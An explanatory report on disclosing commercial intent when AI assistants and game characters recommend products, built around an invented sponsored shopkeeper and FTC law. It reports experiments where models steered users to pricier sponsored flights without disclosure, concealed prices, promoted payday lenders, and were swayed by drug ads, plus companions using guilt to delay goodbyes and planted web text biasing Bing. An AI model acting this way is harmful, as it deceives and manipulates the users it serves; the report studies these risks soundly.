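# Disclosing commercial intent when AI characters and assistants recommend products

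## What commercial disclosure is and where AI characters now recommend products

Commercial disclosure means telling people that a message is advertising, or that whoever recommends a product stands to gain from doing so. It can be a written label such as "Sponsored", a spoken notice, a change of screen or a change of speaker. Newspapers, broadcasters, search engines and social media influencers have all had to work out how to do it. Companies now place advertising in and around conversations with AI systems, so disclosure also has to work when the adviser is a machine that replies to the user.

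The case for requiring disclosure starts from how people use advice. When a friend praises a brand of running shoe, people give the praise weight because it seems to be based only on experience. If the shoe company pays the friend for each pair sold, the praise may still be true, but it is weaker evidence because the friend has a reason to give it regardless of experience. Lawyers call such a tie a material connection, meaning a link between an endorser and a seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, can treat a hidden connection as deceptive even if every statement about the product is accurate.

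Disclosure is a light remedy. The payment stays legal, and nobody checks whether the product is any good. The law gives people one extra fact and relies on them to use it. That requires what researchers call persuasion knowledge, which means knowing when, why and how others try to persuade you, and how to respond. An adult who has seen forty years of advertising has much more of this knowledge than a seven-year-old.

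### Separated ads and woven-in promotion

Two kinds of advertising raised the problem long before AI did. Native advertising is made to look like the editorial or entertainment content around it. For example, a paint manufacturer might pay for an article on redecorating a small kitchen, which a newspaper prints in the same layout as its own reporting. An advergame is a game built to promote a brand, such as a cereal company's free online game in which players collect pieces of the cereal. Without a label, readers and players may not realize that the article or game is an advertisement.

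With AI systems, the most important distinction is whether the promotion is in the system's own words. Suppose someone asks for an enchilada recipe. If a box marked "Sponsored" below the recipe offers a meal kit, that is a separated ad, meaning a labelled advertisement shown apart from the system's own words. If the recipe itself calls for one company's sauce by name because the company paid for the mention, that is a woven-in promotion, which is made through the system's own words or, in a game, its actions. The label on a separated ad shows exactly which part is paid for. It is hard to see where a label would go on a woven-in promotion, which might be a single adjective or the omission of a rival sauce.

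The sponsor is the company that pays or otherwise rewards the AI system's operator for the promotion. An assistant is a general AI chatbot or voice agent that people ask for information, advice or help with a purchase. An AI character is a figure in a game, virtual world, toy or app whose words an AI model generates. AI characters include companions and non-player characters, such as the shopkeepers, guards and villains in games. In this report, "AI agent" means either an assistant or an AI character.

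### Advertising in assistants at the end of 2026

Advertising money has so far gone to assistants, and the companies that run them have mostly kept ads separate from answers. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared the official documentation of the main services as of May 2026. All the paid ads they found in assistants were labelled and set visually apart from the answer. They knew of no publicly documented system that runs an open auction for places inside the generated text, although academic researchers have designed several. Because their survey relies on what companies publish about themselves, it is a good guide to official formats but may miss practices that companies would rather not announce.

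OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT then had over 1.2 billion weekly users, though only those on the Free and Go plans can see ads. The illustration in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) resembles the recipe example. It shows tips for a potluck dinner, then a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit, with a note that ads do not influence the answers.

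OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes how the company keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, the model has no access to the ad on the user's screen unless the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss it. The current conversation and advertisers' bids help determine which ad appears, as do signals such as past chats for users who leave personalisation on. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

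In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates for ads, but gave no figures. Dismissal rates would also be low if users didn't realize they were looking at ads.

The ad formats and eligibility rules have kept changing. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad in October. The company is testing it while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image, and the ad disappears once the image is ready. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the eligibility rules between March and August.

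OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a bigger departure, Sponsored Agents, on 16 September 2026. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent, ask it follow-up questions and then follow a link to the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the format with select US advertisers, and that the conversation carries a label and stays separate from the user's original chat. Everything the sponsored agent says is promotion, so one label has to cover a conversation of any length, and it works only while the user remembers whose agent it is.

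Microsoft has had ads in Copilot, its assistant, since 2023. Microsoft's *Transforming audience engagement with generative AI* (2024) described a redesign that places an ad block below the answer and triggers it based on the whole session rather than only the last question. Before the block appears, Copilot explains how the ads connect to the conversation. Microsoft called this "ad voice" and described it as a summary that acknowledges the unpaid answer and introduces the advertisers' message, "making it more inviting and natural to the conversation".

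The ad voice doesn't fit neatly into one format. The ad block is a separated ad, but the assistant introduces it in its own manner, with a sentence meant to make the shift from advice to advertising feel smooth. A disclosure is supposed to make that shift noticeable. These aims conflict, though one sentence could perhaps serve both if it said outright that paid listings follow.

Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*, found on 27 November 2026 that Copilot was still showing ads to some users. He relied on another person's screenshot, and a dozen or so test queries of his own produced no ads, a small sign that outsiders find it hard to observe ads that depend on the conversation. *Microsoft Ads In AI Overviews on Bing* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Microsoft's confirmation that ads now also appear next to Bing's AI-written summaries, with the example of a hotel ad beside an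 itinerary for Snowdonia. In *Bing AI Mode Ads Getting Harder To See*, Schwartz (2026) thinks Microsoft is making ads in Bing's conversational AI Mode harder to tell from unpaid results.

Google places ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. Qiu and Mei note that Google draws these ads from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns through the existing auction. Google has gone further in AI Mode, where people search by holding a conversation. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October Google extended ads there to ten more countries, promised clear labels, and introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States. Rijo (2026) describes in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* a conversation on 6 November in which carousels of sponsored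 phones and phone cases appeared after two of the turns. Rijo adds that US advertisers cannot opt out of these placements.

Gemini, Google's assistant app, was the exception for most of the year. Google had twice said it had no plans for ads there, and Schwartz still repeated this in late November. Ten days later, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that Google plans to use what people say in conversation to identify commercial intent and show ads in the assistant.

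According to Qiu and Mei, Meta's official documents said in May 2026 that the company may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise content and ads across its platforms, and that Meta AI can help people discover products. The documents did not disclose any paid placement inside the chat. A person might therefore talk to Meta AI about back pain, see nothing commercial in the chat, and see a mattress ad on Instagram the next day. A label would correctly identify the ad as advertising but would not disclose that the chat had influenced it.

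Anthropic has ruled out advertising in its assistant, Claude. According to Qiu and Mei, its published position is that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and Claude will not include product placements nobody asked for. The last two promises are more relevant here because they cover promotion woven into the responses, where a breach would be hardest to see.

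### AI characters in games

Games also use this technology. In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, its online shooting game, during a *Star Wars* season. Players who recruited Vader could talk to him and hear replies in a synthetic version of the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who originally voiced the part. Google's Gemini model generated the words. Within hours, players had coaxed Vader into swearing, and Epic released a fix. This matters for advertising because no writer had approved those lines. A studio that hires an actor to praise a drink can read the script beforehand and add a notice to it, but a studio with an AI character controls the instructions and the filters and learns afterwards what the character said.

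In June 2025 Epic announced the Persona Device, which lets creators who build their own games inside *Fortnite* add AI characters. The creator describes a character's personality and chooses a voice, and the AI handles the conversation. The same year Roblox, where users build and play one another's games and many players are under 13, announced text-generation and speech tools for its creators. Talking characters were among the intended uses. Games therefore have far more possible operators than assistants do, because half a dozen companies run the assistants that most people use, while anyone with a popular *Roblox* game and a sponsor could in principle run a character that sells products.

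Labelled ads beside assistants' answers are documented, as are OpenAI's tests of agents that businesses sponsor. AI characters also appear in games under licence from another company's franchise. Vader's presence in *Fortnite*, for example, promotes *Star Wars* whatever he says. No public evidence shows an AI character in a game recommending a real product because a sponsor paid for the recommendation, but this would be technically easy, since the developer could write the sponsor's wishes into the character's instructions. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance because an unlabelled promotion in a private conversation leaves little for a journalist or a regulator to find.

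### Pip the shopkeeper

Pip, an invented example, is an AI character who keeps a shop in an online game open to all ages. Players talk to Pip by text or voice and buy lanterns, rope and potions with coins they have earned in the game. Pip remembers regular customers and gives decent advice about which potion to use. The maker of a real soft drink now pays the game's developer to have Pip recommend the drink. When a player mentions being tired after a long battle, Pip replies that there is always a cold can of it under the counter.

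Pip's job as a shopkeeper makes this harder to spot. When Pip praises a lantern, the player understands that Pip is trying to sell it, and no real money is at stake. Pip recommends the soft drink in the same voice and from behind the same counter, but the seller is now a company outside the game, and the player would buy the drink in a real shop. Knowing that Pip is selling something in the story may even keep the player from noticing that somebody is also selling something outside it.

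The developer could have chosen a separated ad, with a labelled poster on the shop wall and no mention of the drink from Pip. It could also have copied the Sponsored Agents format by adding a door at the back of the shop that leads to a second character who clearly represents the drink company. The woven-in version is the most natural to play and probably the most valuable to the sponsor, but it leaves the least room for a label.

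### What a disclosure has to accomplish

For disclosure to protect Pip's customers, several things have to happen in order. A legal duty must apply to the recommendation and fall on someone identifiable, whether the developer, the drink company or both. Someone must then give a cue, such as a line of text on the screen or a spoken remark from Pip. The player has to notice the cue, possibly in the middle of a fight or while listening and looking elsewhere. The player then has to understand that a real company paid for Pip's enthusiasm; a child may be able to read the word "sponsored" without understanding this. Finally, that understanding has to change the player's judgement of the drink, since a player who knows about the payment but trusts Pip just as much as before has gained very little.

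Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that Pip's developer gives a cue that fully complies with the law, half the players notice it, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it become more sceptical. The disclosure then works for only one player in eight.

Two more links concern developers who give no cue at all. First, somebody has to detect the breach by showing that Pip praised the drink because of the payment. This is hard because an AI model might well have mentioned a soft drink unprompted, and no two players had the same conversation. Second, a sanction has to follow, and it has to cost the developer more than the promotion earned. Otherwise, the developer has little commercial reason to give the cue, even if it expects the FTC to catch the breach.

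## How payment changes what an AI character says

Once the drink company has paid, the developer has to get Pip to mention the drink. The AI model behind Pip writes each reply from the text it receives: the developer's instructions, any reference material, notes from earlier conversations and the player's latest message. Anyone who can change that text can change what Pip says without retraining the model.

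### Where a sponsor's money can enter

The easiest way to change what a character says is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes for a model and that users normally do not see. Pip's might describe a cheerful shopkeeper who knows the price of every potion. If the developer adds one sentence asking Pip to bring up the drink whenever a player sounds tired, that instruction applies to every player from then on.

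Before replying, many AI systems also search a store of documents for passages close to the user's question and add the best matches to the text the model works from. Pip might draw on a guide to the game's items and places. The drink company could pay for its own page in that guide or, in a design Qiu and Mei describe, bid for a higher score when the software ranks the matches. Pip's instructions would then contain nothing about selling, and the reply would look like any other. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call this paid visibility. They also describe product placement, in which the system names a brand instead of using a generic term such as "a cold drink".

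An agent that can use outside services has to choose among them. If Pip can order real snacks to a player's door through either of two delivery companies, the player sees only what the chosen company stocks, so a payment that influences that choice can matter more than anything that happens afterwards. A search engine that favours its own shopping service still lists rivals further down the page, but Qiu and Mei point out that when an agent chooses the service, the user doesn't see the rivals at all.

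A seller may not need to pay the developer for this, because models choose tools partly by reading short descriptions of them. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between two tools that differed only in their descriptions, one neutral and one heavy with sales language. Adding more sales language did not always increase the effect. The first increase in sales language made the biggest difference, and puffery alone had about the same overall effect as the full sales description.

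Memory makes a sponsor's influence last longer. Pip remembers regular customers because software saves notes about each player and adds them to the text for the next conversation. A note that a player loves the drink, even if the player never said so, would affect every later chat at no further cost. Some agents can also act on a timer, so Pip could message a player on Saturday evening to suggest a can and another round.

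Games give sponsors more ways to influence what a character says, because the developer controls the world as well as the character. The developer can write that everyone in Pip's village drinks the sponsor's brand, or add a quest in which the player fetches a crate of it for a thirsty guard. If the developer makes the can restore more health than any potion, Pip's advice to carry one is correct. The sponsor has then paid to change the facts that Pip reports, so checking Pip's statements for accuracy would reveal nothing wrong.

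An assistant whose operator refuses all advertising can still give commercially influenced advice, because the operator may favour its own products or outsiders may plant text where the model will read it. Nestaas and colleagues, whose work Qiu and Mei cite, manipulated web pages and made Bing's AI 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera. Disclosure doesn't solve this problem, since Pip's developer cannot disclose a promotion that a stranger has planted in the item guide. Qiu and Mei therefore separate these cases by remedy: disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for self-preference and better security for planted text.

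### Measuring the influence

Pip might have praised the drink without any payment, so a player who hears the recommendation has learned nothing certain about its cause. Qiu and Mei therefore define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P(x | …) is the probability, given the conditions after the vertical bar, that the agent recommends the promoted drink x or that the user selects it. The user's preferences are u, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The commercial intervention is π, for example the extra sentence in Pip's prompt, and ∅ means no intervention. The notation do(…), which comes from the statistics of cause and effect, means that somebody deliberately sets the condition, as in an experiment, rather than finding cases where it already holds. Because u and c are the same in both terms, only the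 intervention can account for the difference.

In an invented example, the developer runs 1,000 test conversations in which a player who likes fizzy drinks mentions being tired after a battle. With the paid instruction in place, Pip recommends the drink in 640 of them. When the developer deletes the instruction and reruns the same conversations, Pip recommends the drink in 40, because the brand is famous and appears in the model's training data. The influence is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points. The payment therefore caused roughly 600 of the 640 recommendations, and the other 40 would have happened anyway, but no one can tell which are which by reading the transcripts.

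The result applies only to similar players at similar moments. The two rates might be 3% and 0% when a player asks about lanterns, and 10% and 1% when a player has told Pip about giving up sugar. An average over all conversations would hide that the payment has most of its effect in conversations with tired people who already like fizzy drinks.

The definition depends on having a baseline for comparison. Pip's developer can get one by switching the instruction off, but a player cannot, and neither can a regulator without access to the system. The baseline is also not neutral, because training data biases a model toward famous brands. Qiu and Mei concede that commercial framing and a model's own biases can be hard to tell apart.

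### Four tiers of influence

Qiu and Mei sort commercial interventions into four tiers by what they affect. In the lowest tier, product advertising, the payment affects which product the agent names. This tier includes Pip's remark about the cold can under the counter and nearly all the advertising systems that companies have documented or researchers have designed.

The next tier is content framing, where the payment changes what the reply is about and the brand may never come up. Pip could start treating tiredness as a reason for a cold, caffeinated drink when sleep or a healing potion would do as well. The company that sells most of the cold, caffeinated drinks gains from this without Pip saying its name. Qiu and Mei express it by splitting the probability into steps:

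P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) P(X | u, c)

Here X is a product category or a way of telling the story, and Σ means adding up over all values of X. Suppose that 10% of tired players buy the sponsor's drink if Pip frames tiredness as a matter of caffeine, and 2% do if Pip doesn't. Without payment, Pip uses the caffeine framing in 20% of conversations, so the overall share of buyers is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If payment raises the use of that framing to 70%, the share becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%. The share of buyers rises by four percentage points, even though nobody mentioned the sponsor in these conversations. An experiment by Tohidi and colleagues, cited by Qiu and Mei, showed that this kind of selective emphasis can work on people. Articles written by a language model shifted readers' policy attitudes even when the facts in them stayed the same.

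In behavioural redirection, the payment affects what the user does next. For example, Pip suggests resting at the inn, which has the sponsor's vending machine in the hall. The formula is the same, except that X is replaced by c′, the new situation the user ends up in. Deployed examples are rare, but Qiu and Mei point to the "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" of Perplexity, an AI search company that has reportedly phased them out.

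The highest tier is preference shaping, in which a changed set of preferences, u′, takes that place in the formula. Over several months, Pip might speak of a cold can as the normal way to finish a session, until the player wants one without prompting. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that anyone does this commercially. They infer that it is possible from experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's beliefs, in some cases durably.

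A conventional ad label has to be attached to specific words. When Pip recommends the drink by name, the developer can print "paid promotion" beside the sentence, and the player can see which words the notice covers. Framing is harder to label because it is spread across the whole reply and includes what Pip left out, such as the advice to get some sleep. The suggestion to rest at the inn reads the same whether Pip offers it to help the player or because someone paid for the visits. Preference shaping builds up over many conversations, each of which may seem ordinary. A single reply can also combine several of these techniques, and then a label on the brand name marks only the most obvious one and may lead the player to assume that the rest of the reply is impartial.

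Qiu and Mei describe framing as "invisible by construction", which is true for the user. But the developer knows about it, having signed the contract and written the instruction. It could attach a notice to Pip as a whole, saying that a drink company pays for some of what this shopkeeper says. That notice would be true at every tier, but vague. The player would have reason to doubt everything Pip says, even about lanterns, and still would not know what Pip would have said without the sponsor. A label on a product mention would not tell them that either, since it does not show which product or advice the promotion displaced.

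### What models do when their operator wants a sale

All of this assumes that a model will do what a sponsor wants. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each model played a travel assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights with broadly similar schedules. The non-sponsored flight cost $500 to $699 and the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500, or 1.7 to 3 times as much.

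The system prompt encouraged the model to favour the sponsors but did not require it. One version asked the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", and another said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the result. Averaged over those conditions, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight over half the time.

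The figures on disclosure come from a separate experiment, in which the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. Most models usually brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. On average, 65% of the replies that brought it up didn't mention the sponsorship. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. The table gives both results for five of the models, with the disclosure figures averaged across reasoning settings and customer types.

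| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Raised the sponsored flight but left the sponsorship unmentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often of these five and almost never described it more favourably than the flight the customer had asked for, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed the sponsors hardest and disclosed them most often. A developer who picked a model for Pip because it seemed least inclined to sell might therefore end up with one that doesn't disclose the sponsor when it does sell.

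The 65% figure describes what models do by default when the operator nudges them towards sponsors but doesn't tell them to disclose or hide anything. An instruction to name the sponsor every time might lower the figure a lot, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. Similarly, Pip's developer could truthfully say that nobody asked Pip to keep quiet about the drink company, and most players might still never hear of it.

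Wu and colleagues detected no false statements by the models about price, duration or stops. The models influenced customers' choices through what they selected and emphasized, and sometimes through what they omitted. On average, 21% of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight concealed prices. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers with signs of wealth, such as a job as a neurosurgeon, and 49% of the time to customers such as warehouse workers. This gap was wider when the models reasoned before answering.

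When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though seldom as rarely as the instruction required. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in all but one case, often over 90% of the time. Newer and larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in GPT, but worse in Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

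In the harshest test, the user was short of money for needs such as rent or a brother's insulin, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tested suggested the lenders in at least 60% of replies, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in at most 1%.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two of the original OpenAI models. The open-weight models picked the sponsored flight an average of 47% of the time. When they mentioned a sponsored alternative, 72% of their replies did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. GPT-4o came out at 45%, well below the rate Maier and colleagues inferred from the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI has changed the model since. Both OpenAI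 models promoted payday lending in all 100 of their trials, but that count came from a keyword search that would also have included a reply warning against such loans. Maier and colleagues estimated the resulting error at below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few to support such an exact figure.

In an early version of the study, the judging model could read the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure, and the measured concealment rate was 3%. Anyone who uses an AI judge to check whether Pip discloses its sponsor could make the same mistake.

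Maier and colleagues also found that users can defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This cut sponsored picks from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two from OpenAI. The defence suits people booking flights, who know they are choosing between products. It is unlikely to help a player who is telling a shopkeeper character about a long battle and has no reason to ask for a comparison.

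### When the model reads a labelled ad

The models in the flight experiments had an operator who wanted sales. Omar and colleagues tested models without that pressure in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Shryock reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026) that they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 physician-written cases, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it, so the influence in the formula was between 12 and 13 percentage points.

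In the main experiment of *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), models chose among four drugs, and the ad described one drug without asking the models to recommend it. The ad's effect on their choices varied widely by company. It exceeded 20 points in all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

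The ads shifted models' choices among treatments that a doctor could defend, where a reader would have no reason to be suspicious. They did not clearly make models recommend unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. In a subset of answers with written explanations, only 29.9% mentioned the ad. Jeannot adds that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The models' stated confidence stayed the same.

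An ad can therefore affect a model's advice even when the model can see that it is labelled. But Allouah and colleagues, whose audit Qiu and Mei cite, found that AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those with the platform's endorsement. The results may differ because the shopping labels only disclosed payment, whereas the drug ads also supplied arguments that the models could reuse.

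Separated ads may still affect an assistant's advice if the model can read them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT cannot by default. The drug experiment put the ad in the model's input and asked one question per conversation, so it does not reflect how ads in ChatGPT normally work. It is relevant to a game in which the developer hangs a labelled drinks poster in Pip's shop and includes the poster's text in the room description given to Pip, so that Pip can talk about the surroundings. Players would see the poster as a separate ad, but its text could still influence Pip's advice.

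### What a relationship adds

The flight customers and simulated patients were new to the model, but Pip's regulars have a history with Pip, as do users of companion apps, where the AI character plays a friend or partner. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these characters say when a user tries to leave. In more than a third of the farewells they collected from popular apps, the character used an emotional tactic to delay the goodbye, such as making the user feel guilty for going or hinting at something the user would miss. In their experiments, these tactics kept people in the conversation longer, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did.

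The companions were serving their operators' interest in keeping people on the app, not selling a sponsor's product, but a sponsor could use the same tactic. As a player prepares to log off, Pip might say that it has just put a can on ice for the two of them. The remark gives a sceptical player no argument about the drink to weigh. With a "sponsored" label, the player would know who had paid but might still feel rude for leaving.

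The evidence does not show that a friendly character can make someone believe almost anything, even with months to work on them. De Freitas and colleagues studied how people react to a delayed goodbye and did not test whether a companion can change what they buy. In one of the persuasion experiments that Qiu and Mei cite, Bai and colleagues found that AI-written messages shifted people's views on policy about as much as messages from ordinary people did.

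Those messages did not come from a familiar character, however, so the result doesn't show what months with Pip could do. A view on policy may also be connected to a person's politics and values, which have little to do with choosing between two soft drinks. The developer can write a quest that brings up drinks, so Pip doesn't have to wait for the subject to arise. A sponsor can also profit from effects too small for any one player to notice. If 1 percent of a million players switched to its brand, the company would gain 10,000 customers.

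## When United States law treats a recommendation as advertising

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, is the main federal law that would apply to Pip's paid remark about the soft drink. It contains no rule about labels, sponsors or AI, so the developer's duty to disclose the payment depends on whether silence about it deceives players.

### The deception test

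The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they choose or do. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, issued in December 2015, applies this definition to advertising that looks like something else.

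The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. It judges the overall impression an ad creates, not each statement separately. An ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a third of players take Pip's remark for an ordinary part of the game, the developer can't defend it by showing that the rest guessed a drink company was paying.

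Pip never claims to be unpaid, so the FTC would have to argue that players infer it. According to Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, the FTC can rely on its own reading of an ad if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the ad itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of how people understood the ad. Players of a game that has never carried advertising probably assume that the shopkeeper's opinions are part of the story. In a game full of real brands, the FTC might need a survey to show that players assume this.

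### Guidance on disguised ads and endorsements

The 2015 statement and the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies the test to hidden promotion. Neither is binding law, so if a company departs from them, the FTC must still prove deception under Section 5. Advertisers follow them anyway because they show which facts are likely to lead the FTC to bring a case.

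In the 2015 statement, the FTC treats an ad as deceptive if its format leads people to think it is independent, impartial or from someone other than the advertiser. The formats it lists include "in-game modules". A notice must come at the same time as the misleading impression, so telling people after they click is too late. The FTC also cites its 1967 warning that an ad may copy a news article so exactly that the word "ADVERTISEMENT" above it would not cure the deception.

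The FTC's reasoning about search engines applies most directly to assistants. People expect a search engine to rank results impartially, by relevance, and they would use the results differently if they knew someone had paid for a higher place. The FTC therefore considers undisclosed paid results deceptive. Someone who asks an assistant for a good tent has much the same expectation, and sees fewer alternatives if the assistant names only one.

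A footnote in the 2015 statement is more helpful to game developers. When a company pays to have its product appear in entertainment, the FTC thinks the payment is unlikely to matter to viewers unless the placement makes an objective claim about the product. Without such a claim, viewers have nothing to believe more or less strongly because of the payment. A can of the drink on Pip's counter would probably need no disclosure.

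The Endorsement Guides cover promotional messages that people are likely to take as the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser. Since 2023, the definition of an endorser has covered anyone who "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". Lawyers read this as covering virtual influencers, the computer-generated figures that promote products on social media. JD Supra's *Hey, how do we contract with a virtual influencer?* gives that advice to companies' legal departments. InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* has a title that overstates the point, since the Guides only interpret the statute. The definition still fits Pip well, because Pip only has to appear to be an individual with a view.

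A material connection can be money, free products, a family or business tie, or the possibility of being paid. The endorser has to disclose it if a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect it. The disclosure can leave out the amount paid, but it must describe the connection well enough for people to judge how much it matters.

The disclosure must also be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It has to use the same channel as the endorsement. If Pip speaks the recommendation, players must hear the disclosure, and if the words also appear on screen, the disclosure should be both spoken and written. In interactive media it should be unavoidable. The FTC gives examples of disclosures that fail: one on an influencer's profile page, one behind a link marked "more", and one in small white text on a light background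 in a post that lasts five seconds. By that standard, a line in Pip's character description or in the game's terms of service would not be enough.

### Children in the audience

When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC asks how it would affect ordinary members of that group. The 2015 statement mentions children only in a footnote, which refers to a 1970 policy on television. Under that policy, a disclosure meant to correct a misleading claim to children must be understandable to them and able to attract their attention. A word such as "sponsored" might therefore satisfy the FTC in a game for adults but not in one for eight-year-olds.

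The Guides' section on children is two sentences long. It warns that endorsements addressed to children may be of special concern and that the FTC might question practices it would accept in advertising to adults. It doesn't set an age limit or suggest wording for disclosures.

Pip's game is open to all ages, which makes it harder to decide whose understanding counts. In one example in the FTC's Guides, a company uses online data to find people who speak a particular foreign language and have high cholesterol, then shows them an ad in that language with a disclosure in English. The FTC would judge that disclosure from the perspective of the people the company targeted. A character that adapts to each player targets its audience even more narrowly. If a player tells Pip that they are nine and Pip then recommends the drink, the FTC could argue that the relevant consumer is a nine-year-old,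 although that would extend the example well beyond its facts.

### Five recommendations

Suppose the drink company pays the developer each time Pip mentions the drink. Pip seems to be giving its own opinion, the payment is a material connection, and players have little reason to expect it, so the developer should disclose the payment whenever Pip recommends the drink. The same would apply to a flat fee.

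One of the developer's two serious replies is that Pip is obviously invented. Under the FTC's Guides, two unnamed shoppers who praise a detergent to each other in a television commercial are not endorsers, because viewers can see that the scene is fiction. But those viewers know they are watching a commercial, whereas Pip's customers think they are playing a game. Pip also speaks to them directly and answers something they have just said.

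The developer's other, better argument relies on the footnote about product placement, on the grounds that "There is always a cold can under the counter" makes no objective claim about the drink. This might succeed if Pip said the line to everyone who walked in. But when a player has just mentioned being tired, the line suggests that the drink helps with tiredness, which is a claim about what it does. A label would be prudent, but the FTC's case would be much stronger if Pip said outright that the drink would keep the player alert.

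Disclosure would not make everything Pip might say lawful. If an ad represents that an endorser uses a product, the endorser must really have used it, and Pip cannot have done so. A player is unlikely to be deceived when a cartoon shopkeeper claims to love the taste, but could be when a realistic companion claims the drink cured its headaches.

When Pip sells the developer's own items, such as a gold-plated lantern for real money, the Endorsement Guides add little. An endorsement has to seem to come from someone other than the advertiser, and most players would see the shopkeeper as speaking for the developer. A dollar price beside the lantern also makes the promotion fairly obvious. Section 5 still applies to the pitch, and the developer could violate it if Pip presented the lantern as friendly advice about surviving the next cave and players, especially young ones, didn't realize that the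 purchase would cost real money.

The FTC's Guides give the example of a blogger who independently reviews coffee machines and links to shops that pay the blogger a share of each sale. The blogger must disclose the commission clearly. An assistant that earns a commission is in a similar position, so its operator would have to disclose the commission clearly, next to the recommendation.

That holds only if the commission does not affect the recommendation. In another of the FTC's examples, a website ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher places. The FTC considers those rankings deceptive even if the site discloses that it receives payments, because the payments determine the order. The same is true of a ranking method that favours sellers who have a relationship with the site. An assistant that presents its answer as the best choice for the user while its instructions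 favour sponsors looks much more like the headphone site than the coffee blog. On that reading, the operator of the flight-booking models in the experiment by Wu and colleagues could have faced a deception claim even if the models had named the sponsor every time. A separately labelled paid listing avoids the problem because it isn't presented as part of the ranking.

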